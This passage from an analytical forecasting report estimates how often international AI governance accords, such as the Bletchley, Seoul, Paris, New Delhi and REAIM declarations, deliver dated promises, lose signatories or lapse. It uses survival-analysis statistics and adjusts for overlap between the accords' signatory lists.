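| Seoul Declaration and ministers' statement | 21–22 May 2024 | 27 states and the EU | Non-binding | 2.5 | Proposals on risk thresholds before the next summit: missed | None |
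| Council of Europe convention on AI | 5 Sept 2024 | 20 states and the EU | Treaty, not in force | 2.2 | – | None |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | 10 Sept 2024 | More than 60 states | Non-binding | 2.2 | – | None |
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear decisions | 16 Nov 2024 | US and China | Non-binding | 2.1 | – | None |
| Paris summit statement | 11 Feb 2025 | About 60 | Non-binding | 1.8 | – | None |
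| REAIM Pathways to Action, A Coruña | 5 Feb 2026 | 45 states | Non-binding | 0.8 | Too young | None |
| New Delhi Declaration | 21 Feb 2026 | 88 states and organisations | Non-binding | 0.8 | Too young | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Sept 2026 | Unconfirmed | Non-binding | 0.2 | Too young | None |
| US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | 26 Sept 2026 | US and China | Non-binding | 0.2 | Exchange by November 2026: unconfirmed | None |
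| Paris Call | 9 Nov 2026 | 6 states | Non-binding | 0.1 | Too young | None |

The accords' ages add up to 26.0 accord-years, where one accord-year is one accord observed for one year. Half of that total comes from the four oldest accords, all from 2023. The average accord is less than two years old.

The United States first presented the Political Declaration in February 2023, but this count starts it in November, when other governments joined. Using the earlier date would add 0.7 accord-years. The Council of Europe convention counts from the day it opened for signature, because a state can disown its signature before a treaty takes effect.

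For Question B, the 14 accords have about 460 memberships in total, a few of them held by organisations such as the EU. The memberships have lasted about two years on average, which makes roughly 900 years of membership. That is much larger than the number of accords, but a few dozen governments account for most of it because they signed many of the accords.

### Which promises came due

Few AI accords contain a dated promise that an outsider can check. Three promises qualify for a strict count, which requires a date in the accord itself or, for a deal without a joint text, in the official announcements.

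The G7 leaders told their ministers on 30 October 2023 to finish a policy framework for the Hiroshima Process by the end of the year, and the ministers agreed to one on 1 December. The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration looked forward to meeting again in 2024, and they met in Seoul that May. The third promise, the American–Chinese exchange, is due by November 2026.

A broad count also includes promises that governments made alongside the accords. At Bletchley, the participants backed a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, due before the next summit. An interim version came out on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. In Seoul, ministers aimed to develop proposals on risk thresholds before the summit in France. These thresholds are the points at which an AI model becomes too dangerous to release without safeguards. The Paris statement contained none.

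The broad count also includes dates that hosts announced for the next meeting. The British government said at Bletchley that South Korea would co-host a small summit within six months and France would host a full one within a year. The South Korean summit was about three weeks late and the French one about three months late. The third REAIM summit was also late. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the hosts had planned it for the second half of 2025. It opened on 4 February 2026.

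| Promise | Due | What happened | Strict | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 policy framework | End of 2023 | Agreed 1 Dec 2023 | Met | Met | Met |
| Bletchley signatories meet again | 2024 | Met in May 2024 | Met | Met | Met |
| Scientific report | Before the Seoul summit | Interim version, four days before | – | Met | Met |
| Proposals on risk thresholds | Before the Paris summit | None in the Paris statement | – | Missed | Missed |
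| US–China exchange | November 2026 | Unconfirmed | Open | Missed | Missed |
| Korean summit | Early May 2024 | 21 May 2024 | – | – | Missed |
| French summit | Early Nov 2024 | 10 Feb 2025 | – | – | Missed |
| Third REAIM summit | End of 2025 | 4 Feb 2026 | – | – | Missed |
| **Delivered** | | | **2 of 2, one open** | **3 of 5** | **3 of 8** |

The strict rate is 100% and the broad rate is 38%, so the choice of rule matters more than any single result. The middle column leaves out the hosts' planned dates, on the view that the signatories did not commit to them. Its rate is 3 in 5, or 60%, and it is the most sensible count for Question A. The strict count discards too much when so few promises have come due, and the broad count gives one accord too much weight, since four of its eight promises come from Bletchley.

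The three misses that appear only in the broad count were delays. With four months' grace, the broad count would rise to 6 in 8. The delays still count as misses for Question A, which covers on-time delivery, but a reader who only wants to know whether a promised summit will ever happen should expect a higher rate.

All eight promises were to hold a meeting or write a document. None required a government to restrict an AI model or admit an inspector. The count is therefore most useful for forecasting whether the next report or summit will be on time.

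### Did the American–Chinese exchange take place?

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the site ChinaTechNews, quotes the White House as saying that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council as saying "in November 2026". A meeting in October would have fit only the White House's wording. The end of November is the latest date that fits both in ordinary usage.

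China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported talks on 21 September, but these do not count because they came several days before the leaders made the promise. The next round had not yet taken place on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece on what the dialogue should cover next, still described the round as set for that month.

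Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, between those two reports. A week earlier, the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) had linked the new dialogue to Shenzhen, so officials may have treated the summit as the promised exchange. The summit coverage does not show whether they did. AsiaOne reports that Bessent listed the agreement on military AI among the trip's main achievements, but does not mention a round of the dialogue.

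The Chinese Commerce Ministry announced that the two governments' new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The governments would probably have publicised the AI round too, so the lack of a clear announcement is weak evidence that it did not happen. The evidence is only weak because security talks are often more discreet.

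The promise is a miss in the middle count because Question A requires that an outsider be able to confirm delivery. If confirmation turns up, the count becomes 4 in 5. A more lenient coder could reach the same figure by accepting the leaders' conversation on military AI as an exchange of views on risk, but that would be generous. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, says in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the two sides planned to use the November round to work on specific problems, including how to grade AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly.

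The incident channel had no due date, so it does not enter the count. It would also be hard to score, because a coder could record that the channel exists without learning whether it works. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it, and EconoTimes adds that public statements do not identify who would staff it.

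### What adding company pledges would do

Companies have made far more AI promises than states have, and including them would give the forecaster more data. The best evidence on how well companies keep these promises comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They scored 16 companies on eight commitments made to the Biden administration, using only the companies' public disclosures. Scores ranged from 13% to 83% and averaged just over 50%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained AI model.

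If a forecaster adds each company to the count as one result, the 16 companies contribute about 8.5 successes, at an average of 53%. The table shows how this changes the three counts of state promises.

| Count | States only | States and companies |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 of 2 (100%) | 10.5 of 18 (58%) |
| Middle | 3 of 5 (60%) | 11.5 of 21 (55%) |
| Broad | 3 of 8 (38%) | 11.5 of 24 (48%) |

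The mixed rates look more stable only because of the companies, which supply 16 of the 21 results in the middle count and shrink the gap between strict and broad from 62 points to 10. A forecast based on these rates for a promise between governments would mostly reflect how much Apple or OpenAI discloses about its security.

The scores also measure something different from Question A, which concerns yes-or-no results by a due date. They are percentages on a scoring guide, and a company that protects its model weights without saying so scores the same as one that does nothing. Companies also have different reasons to keep their word, since they answer to customers, shareholders and regulators, while governments mostly answer to voters and one another.

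The list leaves out the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul and New Delhi summits for the same reasons. In New Delhi, companies promised to publish data on how people use their systems and to test the systems in more languages (Nolan 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*).

### Is declining the next declaration an exit?

If only withdrawals and public disavowals count as exits, no signatory has exited an AI accord since 2023. The doubtful cases are governments that signed one declaration and then declined to sign the next in the series.

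In the military series, the United States endorsed the texts from The Hague and Seoul but declined the one from A Coruña. China endorsed only the Hague text, according to RSIS. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, suggests that China endorsed neither earlier text, but it describes the two as a single "blueprint for action", which was the title of the Seoul text alone.

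At the general AI summits, the United States and Britain signed at Bletchley and Seoul, then declined to sign the Paris statement. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. China signed at Bletchley, did not sign the ministers' statement in Seoul, and signed again in Paris.

China's return is one reason not to treat such refusals as exits. Nolan reports that the United States also came back, endorsing the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026, a year after refusing the Paris one. Anyone who coded the Paris refusal as an exit would have to code the New Delhi endorsement as a return, although the United States had never said it was abandoning Bletchley.

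A successor may also require more than the text before it. The A Coruña document set out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and sharing information about national oversight. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. A government can reject those policies and still support the vaguer text it signed in 2023. Dawn reported that other governments hesitated because of tensions between the United States and Europe. Those tensions have little to do with the content of either document.

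One argument for the broader reading is that a government's refusal to sign the next declaration may be the only visible evidence that it has quietly lost interest in an earlier one. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected centralised oversight of AI even though his government endorsed the declaration.

The choice has a large effect on the rate. If we count every earlier text in the series that a government had signed, the refusals by the United States, Britain and China affect eight memberships (four American, two British and two Chinese). That is 1.7% of the 460 memberships in about two years, compared with a starting rate of 1% over five years. More than 60 states endorsed the REAIM text in Seoul, but only 45 endorsed the one in A Coruña, so at least 15 other governments dropped out between the two. Including them brings the total to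 at least 23 memberships, or 5%.

The strict count is right for Question B because Schmidt's treaty data also include only formal exits. Comparing a broad AI rate with a strict historical rate would make AI accords look much less stable than other agreements simply because the criteria differed. Refusals are better evidence for a separate forecast of who will sign the next declaration.

Even that forecast takes time to check, because some states sign late. Of the 85 states at A Coruña, 35 signed on the day. RSIS counted 40 by late February, and the official list in REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since reached 45. A coder who stopped counting on the first day would have recorded refusals for ten governments that later signed.

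The Biden–Xi statement raises a similar problem. In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, and every nuclear-armed state, including the United States and China, voted against it or abstained. Those votes do not amount to disowning the statement's promise of human control, since the governments may have objected to the resolution's wording or to outside limits on their arsenals. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting suggests that the next American administration kept the idea of human control and extended it from nuclear weapons to major military operations in general.

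### The convention and the summit series

The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty on the list, and it has not entered into force. To do so, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council, which is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait.

As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatures and one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) dates to 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so no member state had ratified it yet. Even if four more governments had ratified the next day, the convention could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

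This slow progress does not count as a failed delivery, because the signatories did not promise to ratify by any date, or as a lapse, because a treaty that has not entered into force cannot have ended. No signatory has exited either. The database's column for renunciations is empty, and the United States, which signed under Biden in September 2024, is still listed.

It is harder to judge whether the declarations have lapsed, because they have no expiry date. One workable test is whether anyone still maintains the series that an accord belongs to. The general AI summits pass that test. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the series has hosts through 2028, though it still depends on informal arrangements and an improvised secretariat. The agenda has moved since Bletchley from safety towards investment and access, but the scientific report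 that the Bletchley participants backed is still being published.

The REAIM series is less secure. RSIS notes that the A Coruña summit ended without any indication of a fourth. But the three summits were 19 and 17 months apart, so on that schedule the next would not be due until the second half of 2027. The Netherlands and South Korea have also taken the subject to the UN, where a 2025 resolution called for three days of talks in Geneva in June 2026. The strict count therefore records no lapse, though a broad count could record up to three, one for each REAIM text, if the series turns out to be over.

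### Strict and broad counts

| Outcome | Unit | Strict count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Dated promise | 2 of 2, one open | 3 of 8 |
| Exit | One state's membership of one accord | 0 of about 460 | At least 23 of about 460 |
| Lapse | Accord | 0 of 14 | Up to 3 of 14 |
| Effect | Accord | 0 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

Only the Bletchley Declaration may have had an effect. Its signatories wanted a shared scientific understanding of AI risk, and the report that followed gives governments a common account of the evidence. I left this effect out of the strict count because no one has shown that governments would have lacked such an account without the declaration, or that they act differently because of it.

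Four accords are too recent to have produced a delivery result: the A Coruña text, the New Delhi Declaration, the Call for Control and the Paris Call. The Paris Call may never produce one, since it sets no deadlines. These four contribute only 1.9 of the 26.0 accord-years. Of the other ten, five have produced no dated promise to score, although all of those five except the Paris statement are more than two years old. The delivery record therefore comes from the remaining five accords, including the American–Chinese dialogue, whose result is unconfirmed.

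## Correcting for the short time the accords have been observed

Under the strict count, the 14 AI accords have had no exits or lapses. This is weaker evidence of durability than it may seem, because the accords average less than two years old and few agreements of any kind fail that early. To learn from accords this young, a forecaster has to account for how long each one has been at risk of failing, as well as whether it has failed.

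### Cases that have not finished

Statisticians call a case censored if its outcome had not occurred when observation stopped. None of the 14 AI accords has lapsed, so all of them are censored for that outcome. The Bletchley Declaration, for example, has lasted 3.1 years so far, and its full lifetime could be 4 years or 40.

It is easy to misclassify young agreements as short-lived. In *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, Budlong (2021) studied 29 arms control agreements to find which design features were associated with a long life, and counted an agreement as long-lived if it had lasted more than 24 years. Seven agreements did not fit the resulting pattern, and all seven had entered into force too recently to pass the threshold. One was the Proliferation Security Initiative, a 2003 scheme for intercepting shipments of weapons of mass destruction, which counted as short-lived even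 though it was still running when Budlong wrote 18 years later. Budlong acknowledges the problem and suggests that later researchers use a hazard model, which accounts for each agreement's age.

Leaving out agreements that had not ended distorts the result even more. In Nyarko's data, the American agreements that ended had lasted 7.3 years on average. If that were the typical lifetime, about one agreement in seven would end each year. Adding the years observed for the 80% that had not ended brings the rate back to 1.2% a year, which implies an average lifetime of about 80 years.

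Counting in accord-years avoids these mistakes. Each accord adds its age to the total, whether or not it has failed, and the hazard is the number of failures divided by that total. The AI accords have 26.0 accord-years and no lapses.

### Turning long-run figures into yearly hazards

The hazard is the chance per year that an accord still standing will fail. Historical sources often give a cumulative figure instead, such as the share of agreements that ended within 30 years. If that share is P and the period is t years, the average hazard is

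h = −ln(1 − P) / t,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The starting rates from Nyarko's study were 39% for executive agreements and 14% for Senate treaties, both over about 30 years. They convert to hazards of 1.7% and 0.5% a year. Simply dividing 39% by 30 would give 1.3%, which is too low because an agreement that has already ended cannot end again, so fewer remain at risk in the later years.

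If each accord fails at a yearly rate h, the chance of seeing no failures in T accord-years is e^(−hT). Over 26 accord-years, that chance is 65% if AI accords are as fragile as executive agreements and 88% if they are as durable as Senate treaties. A record with no failures is therefore likely in both cases, and only about 1.4 times as likely in the second. A forecaster who started out thinking the two cases equally likely would now put the chance that AI accords are as durable as Senate treaties at 58%.

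The accords would have to be observed for much longer to tell the two hazards apart. A clean record becomes ten times as likely under the lower hazard as under the higher one only after about 197 accord-years. The present 14 accords add 14 accord-years each year, so they would reach that total in 2039.

### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose that a forecaster had no historical data and wanted to know the highest hazard consistent with the AI record. One common standard is to reject any hazard that would have had less than a 5% chance of producing a record this clean. Setting e^(−hT) equal to 0.05 gives hT ≈ 3, so the limit is

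h = 3 / T.

With no lapses observed in 26 accord-years, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 3/26, or 11.5% a year, on the hazard of lapse. That is equivalent to a 44% chance of lapse within five years. From the AI record alone, a forecaster can't exclude either a hazard this high or one close to zero.

### Updating a hazard

Historical data narrow that range. The beta distribution suits a rate for cases that either succeed or fail, such as dated promises. The gamma distribution is the usual choice for the rate of events that can happen at any time. In Gamma(a, b), a likewise acts as a count of failures and b as the number of accord-years in which they occurred, so the mean hazard is a/b.

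The update is as simple as the one for the beta distribution. If the hazard is h and stays constant, the number of failures follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and the probability of k failures in T accord-years is proportional to h^k × e^(−hT). The density of the gamma prior is proportional to h^(a−1) × e^(−bh). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, and the posterior is Gamma(a + k, b + T), with a mean of

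(a + k) / (b + T).

Here b does the job of the prior size m, except that it measures the prior in accord-years. The chance that an accord fails within the next t years is

1 − ((b + T) / (b + T + t))^(a + k).

For lapse, the average hazard of 1.2% a year in Nyarko's data corresponds to one lapse in 83 years, or a Gamma(1, 83) prior. Adding 26 accord-years without a lapse gives Gamma(1, 109). The mean hazard falls to 0.9% a year, and the chance of lapse within five years falls from 5.7% to 4.4%. There is now a 95% chance that the hazard is below 2.7% a year, which is equivalent to a 13% chance of lapse over five years. The rule of three, which uses only the accords' own record, gave a five-year limit of 44%, so most of the reassurance comes from the older agreements.

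Setting a to 1 keeps the prior weak. If the nearly 130,000 agreement-years in Nyarko's data counted in full, they would far outweigh the 26 from AI accords.

The table shows the same calculation for four prior hazards. The last is for a forecaster who thinks declarations are weaker than executive agreements by a factor of 3.3, the same factor by which executive agreements are weaker than Senate treaties.

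| Prior hazard taken from | Prior | Hazard before | Hazard after | Five-year lapse before | Five-year lapse after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate treaties | Gamma(1, 200) | 0.5% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| All American agreements | Gamma(1, 83) | 1.2% | 0.9% | 5.7% | 4.4% |
| Executive agreements | Gamma(1, 60) | 1.7% | 1.2% | 7.7% | 5.5% |
| About 3.3 times executive agreements | Gamma(1, 18) | 5.6% | 2.3% | 22% | 10% |

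The absence of lapses so far hardly changes the low estimates but halves the highest one. If declarations lapsed at more than 5% a year, one or two would probably have done so by now. Given these figures, 4% to 10% is a reasonable estimate of the chance that an AI declaration will lapse within five years.

The broad count includes up to three lapses. With the second prior in the table, three lapses would raise the mean hazard to 3.7% a year and the five-year chance to 16%.

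### Exits, counted by signatory

Question B is measured in state-years, each of which is one state's membership of one accord for one year. The 14 accords have produced about 900 state-years. Up to 370 come from two 2023 accords, the REAIM text from The Hague and the American-led Political Declaration, because both are relatively old and have 50 or more members.

The starting rate of 1% over five years is a hazard of about 0.2% a year, so Gamma(1, 500), which has that mean, can serve as a weak prior. The updated rate depends almost entirely on what counts as an exit.

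| Count | Exits in 900 state-years | Updated hazard | Chance of exit within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before counting AI accords | – | 0.2% | 1% |
| Strict: withdrawals and public disavowals | 0 | 0.07% | 0.4% |
| Adding American, British and Chinese refusals to sign a successor | 8 | 0.6% | 3% |
| Broad: adding the other states that dropped out of the REAIM series | At least 23 | 1.7% | 8% |

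The strict result of 0.4% is too low to use as it stands. The calculation treats 900 state-years as 900 separate pieces of evidence, although a policy change by one government can end several memberships at once. The broad result of 8% is too high because it adds refusals to a prior based on formal exits.

Treaty exits and AI exits also have to be dated the same way. Schmidt dates each withdrawal to the day the state announced it, which fits the rule of dating an AI exit to the first public disavowal. Dating treaty exits to the day they took effect would make early exits look rarer, because most international organisations impose a waiting period of six months to a year. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) report this figure in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* and also find that states carry out only about one in ten of their threats to withdraw. A threat to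 leave an AI accord should therefore not count as an exit. If every exit began with a threat, counting threats as exits would make the hazard about ten times too high.

About half of the states that leave an organisation later return to it, but they still count as exits under Question B. A forecaster who wants to know whether a state will be a member on the fifth anniversary needs only a slightly lower figure, because returns can take a long time. The United States, for example, left the UN's cultural agency, UNESCO, in 1983 and came back 20 years later.

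### Does the risk stay constant?

The gamma-Poisson update assumes that an accord is as likely to fail in its first year as in its fifth. If the risk changes with age, the AI record is a poor guide to failure rates in later years, because it mostly covers the accords' early years.

| Year of an accord's life | AI accord-years observed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| First | 11.1 | 43% |
| Second | 8.8 | 34% |
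| Third | 5.0 | 19% |
| Fourth | 1.1 | 4% |
| Fifth | 0 | 0% |

More than three quarters of the record comes from accords in their first two years. A five-year forecast also covers the fourth and fifth years, for which there is almost no evidence from AI accords.

Nyarko's averages suggest that the American agreements that failed did so somewhat early. They had lasted 7.3 years on average, while those still in force when the study closed had been running for about 17. If the risk of failure had been the same every year, the failures would have been spread fairly evenly over the period, and the average age at failure would have been above 8 years, probably nearer 10.

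Fixed terms may explain much of this. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, replies to Nyarko that governments often design agreements to expire. In a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN register, more than half had a limited term. American food-aid agreements originally ran for three years, and the United States and Taiwan concluded four between 1957 and 1967. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 also had a limited term. Its members revised their export quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% over that time. Koremenos argues that the expiry dates made cooperation last longer, since African producers would not have accepted a permanent quota based on the market of 1962. In Nyarko's data, each such expiry counts as an ending, as START I's does, even if a new agreement follows.

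This criticism affects the starting rates as well as the timing. If many of the recorded endings were planned, a hazard of 1.2% a year overstates how often agreements break down. Koremenos also finds that executive agreements are far more likely than Senate treaties to have a limited term, so part of the 3.3-fold gap between them reflects planned expiry rather than weak commitment. The upper end of the starting range for Question B, 2.5%, relied on that gap and is therefore probably too high.

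The chance that a fixed-term agreement will expire is almost zero until its term ends, when it becomes large. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze American and Soviet missile numbers for five years from 1972. Observers could not have learned from its first three years what would happen in 1977. New START, signed in 2010, lasted until 2026 only because the two governments extended it in 2021.

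Most AI declarations have no expiry date, but each new summit creates a similar risk because governments can renew a text, replace it or let it drop. If the REAIM series kept to its past schedule, its next summit would be in the second half of 2027, so a lapse in its texts would not be visible until then.

### Changes of leader

The risk of exit also depends on politics outside the accord. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that states tend to leave organisations after their policy preferences diverge from those of other members, or while their relative power is declining. Both changes usually take years, which is a reason to expect the risk of exit to rise as an accord ages. But a change of leader can cause the same divergence suddenly, and Schmidt cites earlier research showing that new leaders change how far their states comply with treaties.

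American membership of UNESCO shows how much exits can depend on who is president. The United States left under Ronald Reagan, returned under George W. Bush, left again under Trump in 2018 and returned under Biden in 2023. In 2025 the second Trump administration announced another departure, effective 31 December 2026.

The same effect is visible in four accords that the United States disowned during Trump's first term.

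| Accord | Start | American exit announced | Age at exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | December 2015 | June 2017 | 1.5 years |
| Iran nuclear deal | July 2015 | May 2018 | 2.8 years |
| Arms Trade Treaty | September 2013 (US signature) | April 2019 | 5.6 years |
| INF Treaty | December 1987 | October 2018 | 30.9 years |

The four exits came within two years of one another, although the accords ranged in age from 18 months to three decades. The timing of the US exits followed the presidential calendar much more closely than the age of the accords. Because this sample includes only accords that the United States left, it shows when exits happened but can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

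Eight of the 14 AI accords predate Trump's return to office in January 2025. The United States had joined all eight and has formally left none of them, which is better evidence that accords last than if the eight had never faced a change of president. The other six have not yet faced one. The next change is due in January 2029, well within the first five years of an accord signed now.

Historical rates may also change over time. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas counted 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, three or four a year, and found no recent increase. Their data stop before January 2026, when the United States announced plans to leave 66 international bodies. Only a handful of the 66 were formal intergovernmental organisations, and the country belongs to about 90 of those. The announcement is a reason to use a higher exit rate for the United States, but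 it is weaker evidence of a general rise in withdrawals than 66 exits from formal organisations would be.

### What a rising hazard does to the forecast

To show how much the assumption matters, the table applies the rule of three to the ages of the 14 accords under three patterns of risk. For each pattern, it gives a new accord's highest five-year chance of lapse consistent with none of the 14 having lapsed so far.

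| How the hazard changes with age | Upper limit on lapse within five years |
|---|---|
| Falls, so that it is half as high at four years as at one | 32% |
| Stays constant | 44% |
| Rises in proportion to age | 67% |

If the hazard of lapse rises with age, the many young accords provide little reassurance because they have only been through their safest years. A rising hazard also raises the central estimate considerably. If the hazard averages 1.2% a year over an accord's first two years and stays constant, the chance of lapse within five years is about 6%. If it has the same two-year average but rises in proportion to age, it reaches 6% a year by the fifth anniversary, and the five-year chance is 14%.

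The evidence doesn't settle which pattern fits AI accords. American agreements failed early partly because many had short terms, and most declarations have no such terms. Exits follow changes of government, and the older an accord is, the more likely it is that a government has changed since it was signed. A forecaster can reasonably keep the constant hazard for the central estimate and use the rising one to set the upper end of the range.

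### Comparing accords at the same age

An AI accord that has lasted two years should be compared with older agreements when they were two years old. At a lapse rate of 1.2% a year, a group of ordinary American agreements observed for 26 agreement-years would be expected to have about 0.3 lapses, with a 73% chance of none. The AI accords' record is typical for their age, so it is no evidence that they are unusually durable.

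The exit record appears more informative. At an exit rate of 0.2% a year, 900 state-years should have produced about 1.8 exits, and the chance of none would be 17% if states decided independently. At 2.5% over five years, the top of the starting range, the expected number would be 4.5 and the chance of none about 1%. Governments do not decide independently, so the 1% figure overstates the case against a high exit rate.

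A treaty's good start can reveal little about how long it will last. After two years, the INF Treaty and the Iran deal both had clean records. By 3.8 years, the age of the oldest AI accord, the United States had left the Iran deal. At the same age, both sides of the INF Treaty had met its deadline for destroying missiles and neither had moved to leave, and the treaty lasted another 28 years.

### Why early promises make delivery look better

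The short window affects the estimate of delivery less because a dated promise can be checked on its due date. The G7's policy framework was due two months after the leaders asked for it, and the ministers' proposals on risk thresholds were due about nine months after the Seoul meeting. The AI record therefore already has several completed cases for Question A.

But the promises that fall due first may be the easiest ones. Governments can agree on a document or a meeting within months, while a new law or an inspection system takes years. Suppose an accord contains ten promises. Six are easy, fall due within a year and have an 80% chance of delivery. Four are hard, fall due after three years or more and have a 30% chance. The expected delivery rate for the whole accord is 60%, but after two years a forecaster would see results only for the easy promises and expect a rate of 80%.

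The actual sequence fits this pattern. By the end of May 2024, the middle count would have been 3 in 3. The missing proposals on risk thresholds lowered the rate to 3 in 4 in February 2025, and the unconfirmed American–Chinese exchange lowered it to 3 in 5 at the end of November 2026. With five results, this could easily be chance. If three successes and two failures came in random order, the successes would all come first one time in ten. The American–Chinese promise also had a short deadline, so its failure, if it was one, does not show that promises with long deadlines are harder to keep.

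Changes of government may contribute to the pattern, because a promise with a long deadline is more likely to be left to people who did not make it. The leaders who asked for the G7 framework were still in office when their ministers agreed on it a month later. Between the Seoul meeting and the Paris summit, both Britain and the United States changed governments.

The way a coder enters results can add a second upward bias. Governments can keep a promise before its due date but can only miss it once the date has passed. The Bletchley signatories, for example, had until the end of 2024 to meet again and did so in May. A coder who records successes as they happen and failures when they fall due will always have a few early successes with no matching failures. Entering every promise on its due date, whether it was kept or missed, removes this bias but does not correct for hard promises that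 are still years from their deadlines.

The starting rate of 60% has a similar limit, because the Toronto analysts choose pledges that governments can act on within a year. Both records therefore suit promises due within about a year, for which 60% needs no correction. Rapson and Kirton found 37% lower odds for multi-year G20 pledges, which would reduce a 60% chance to 49%. Early scoring accounts for some of that drop, so a reasonable estimate for a multi-year promise lies between 49% and 60%.

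## Correcting for accords that share the same signatories

The calculations so far have treated the 14 AI accords and their 460 memberships as independent pieces of evidence, although the same few dozen governments signed most of the accords. The usual correction is to replace the number of accords with the effective number, which is the number of independent accords that would provide the same amount of information.

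### How far the signatory lists overlap

REAIM's list for the A Coruña text has 45 states, 39 of which (87%) also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration two weeks later. The six that did not are Ecuador, Georgia, Ghana, Pakistan, Panama and Türkiye. The New Delhi list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has grown slightly since the summit, to 90 states and two organisations.

Some overlap would occur by chance, because almost half of the UN's 193 members endorsed New Delhi. But among the 148 members that did not endorse the A Coruña text, only 51 (34%) endorsed New Delhi.

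Three earlier lists show the same pattern. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 states and the EU, and notes that New Zealand joined in October 2024. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, includes the ministers' statement and its list of 27 states, 25 of which had been at Bletchley. The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) lists the 46 states that had joined when the declaration took effect, 34 of which later endorsed the A Coruña text.

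| Accord | States on the list | Also endorsed New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 29 | 27 (93%) |
| Political Declaration on military AI, at launch | 46 | 37 (80%) |
| Seoul ministers' statement | 27 | 25 (93%) |
| REAIM text from A Coruña | 45 | 39 (87%) |

Eleven governments are on all five lists: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and Spain.

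Even separate signatures may come from one discussion. All 27 EU members endorsed the New Delhi text, and 22 of them endorsed the A Coruña text, making up almost half of its endorsers. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that the members' delegations voted unanimously on 6 February 2025 to endorse the Paris summit statement, four days before the summit opened.

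The later texts also endorse earlier work. The Seoul Declaration explicitly builds on Bletchley and supports the code of conduct from the Hiroshima Process. The Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada's office published with a list of signatories, commends both earlier summits. A government that came to dislike this approach to AI would therefore have reason to turn against several accords at once. One event can also lead governments to sign unrelated accords. The Dutch government's Treaty Database shows that Canada and Japan signed the Council of Europe convention on 11 February 2025, the day the Paris summit closed.

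Signatory overlap does not measure how similarly the accords will turn out, since a government can keep one promise and break another. Overlap also depends on which countries the hosts invite. Russia is on the New Delhi list but could not endorse the 2024 REAIM text because the hosts did not invite it.

### What the change of US administration explains

The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security*, prepared for a UN committee in October 2025, calls efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive" and rejects "centralized control and global governance over AI". This is the position of the Trump administration, which took office on 20 January 2025. A single policy like this could cause refusals across many accords, but this one explains only some of the refusals on record.

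| Refusal to sign | Date | Does the US change explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| China, Seoul ministers' statement | May 2024 | No, it came earlier |
| China, REAIM text from Seoul | September 2024 | No, it came earlier |
| United States, Paris statement | February 2025 | Probably |
| Britain, Paris statement | February 2025 | No evidence that it does |
| United States, REAIM text from A Coruña | February 2026 | Probably |
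| China, REAIM text from A Coruña | February 2026 | Unlikely, since China had refused the previous text |
| At least 15 other states, REAIM text from A Coruña | February 2026 | Perhaps in part |

China's refusals began while Joe Biden was still president. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) lists China, India and Israel among the states that attended the Seoul summit in September 2024 but declined to endorse its text.

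Britain refused the Paris statement at the same time as the United States, which suggests a connection. The prime minister's spokesperson told Reuters only that Britain would sign initiatives in its national interest. A year later Britain endorsed the A Coruña text and the United States did not, so Britain was not simply following American policy.

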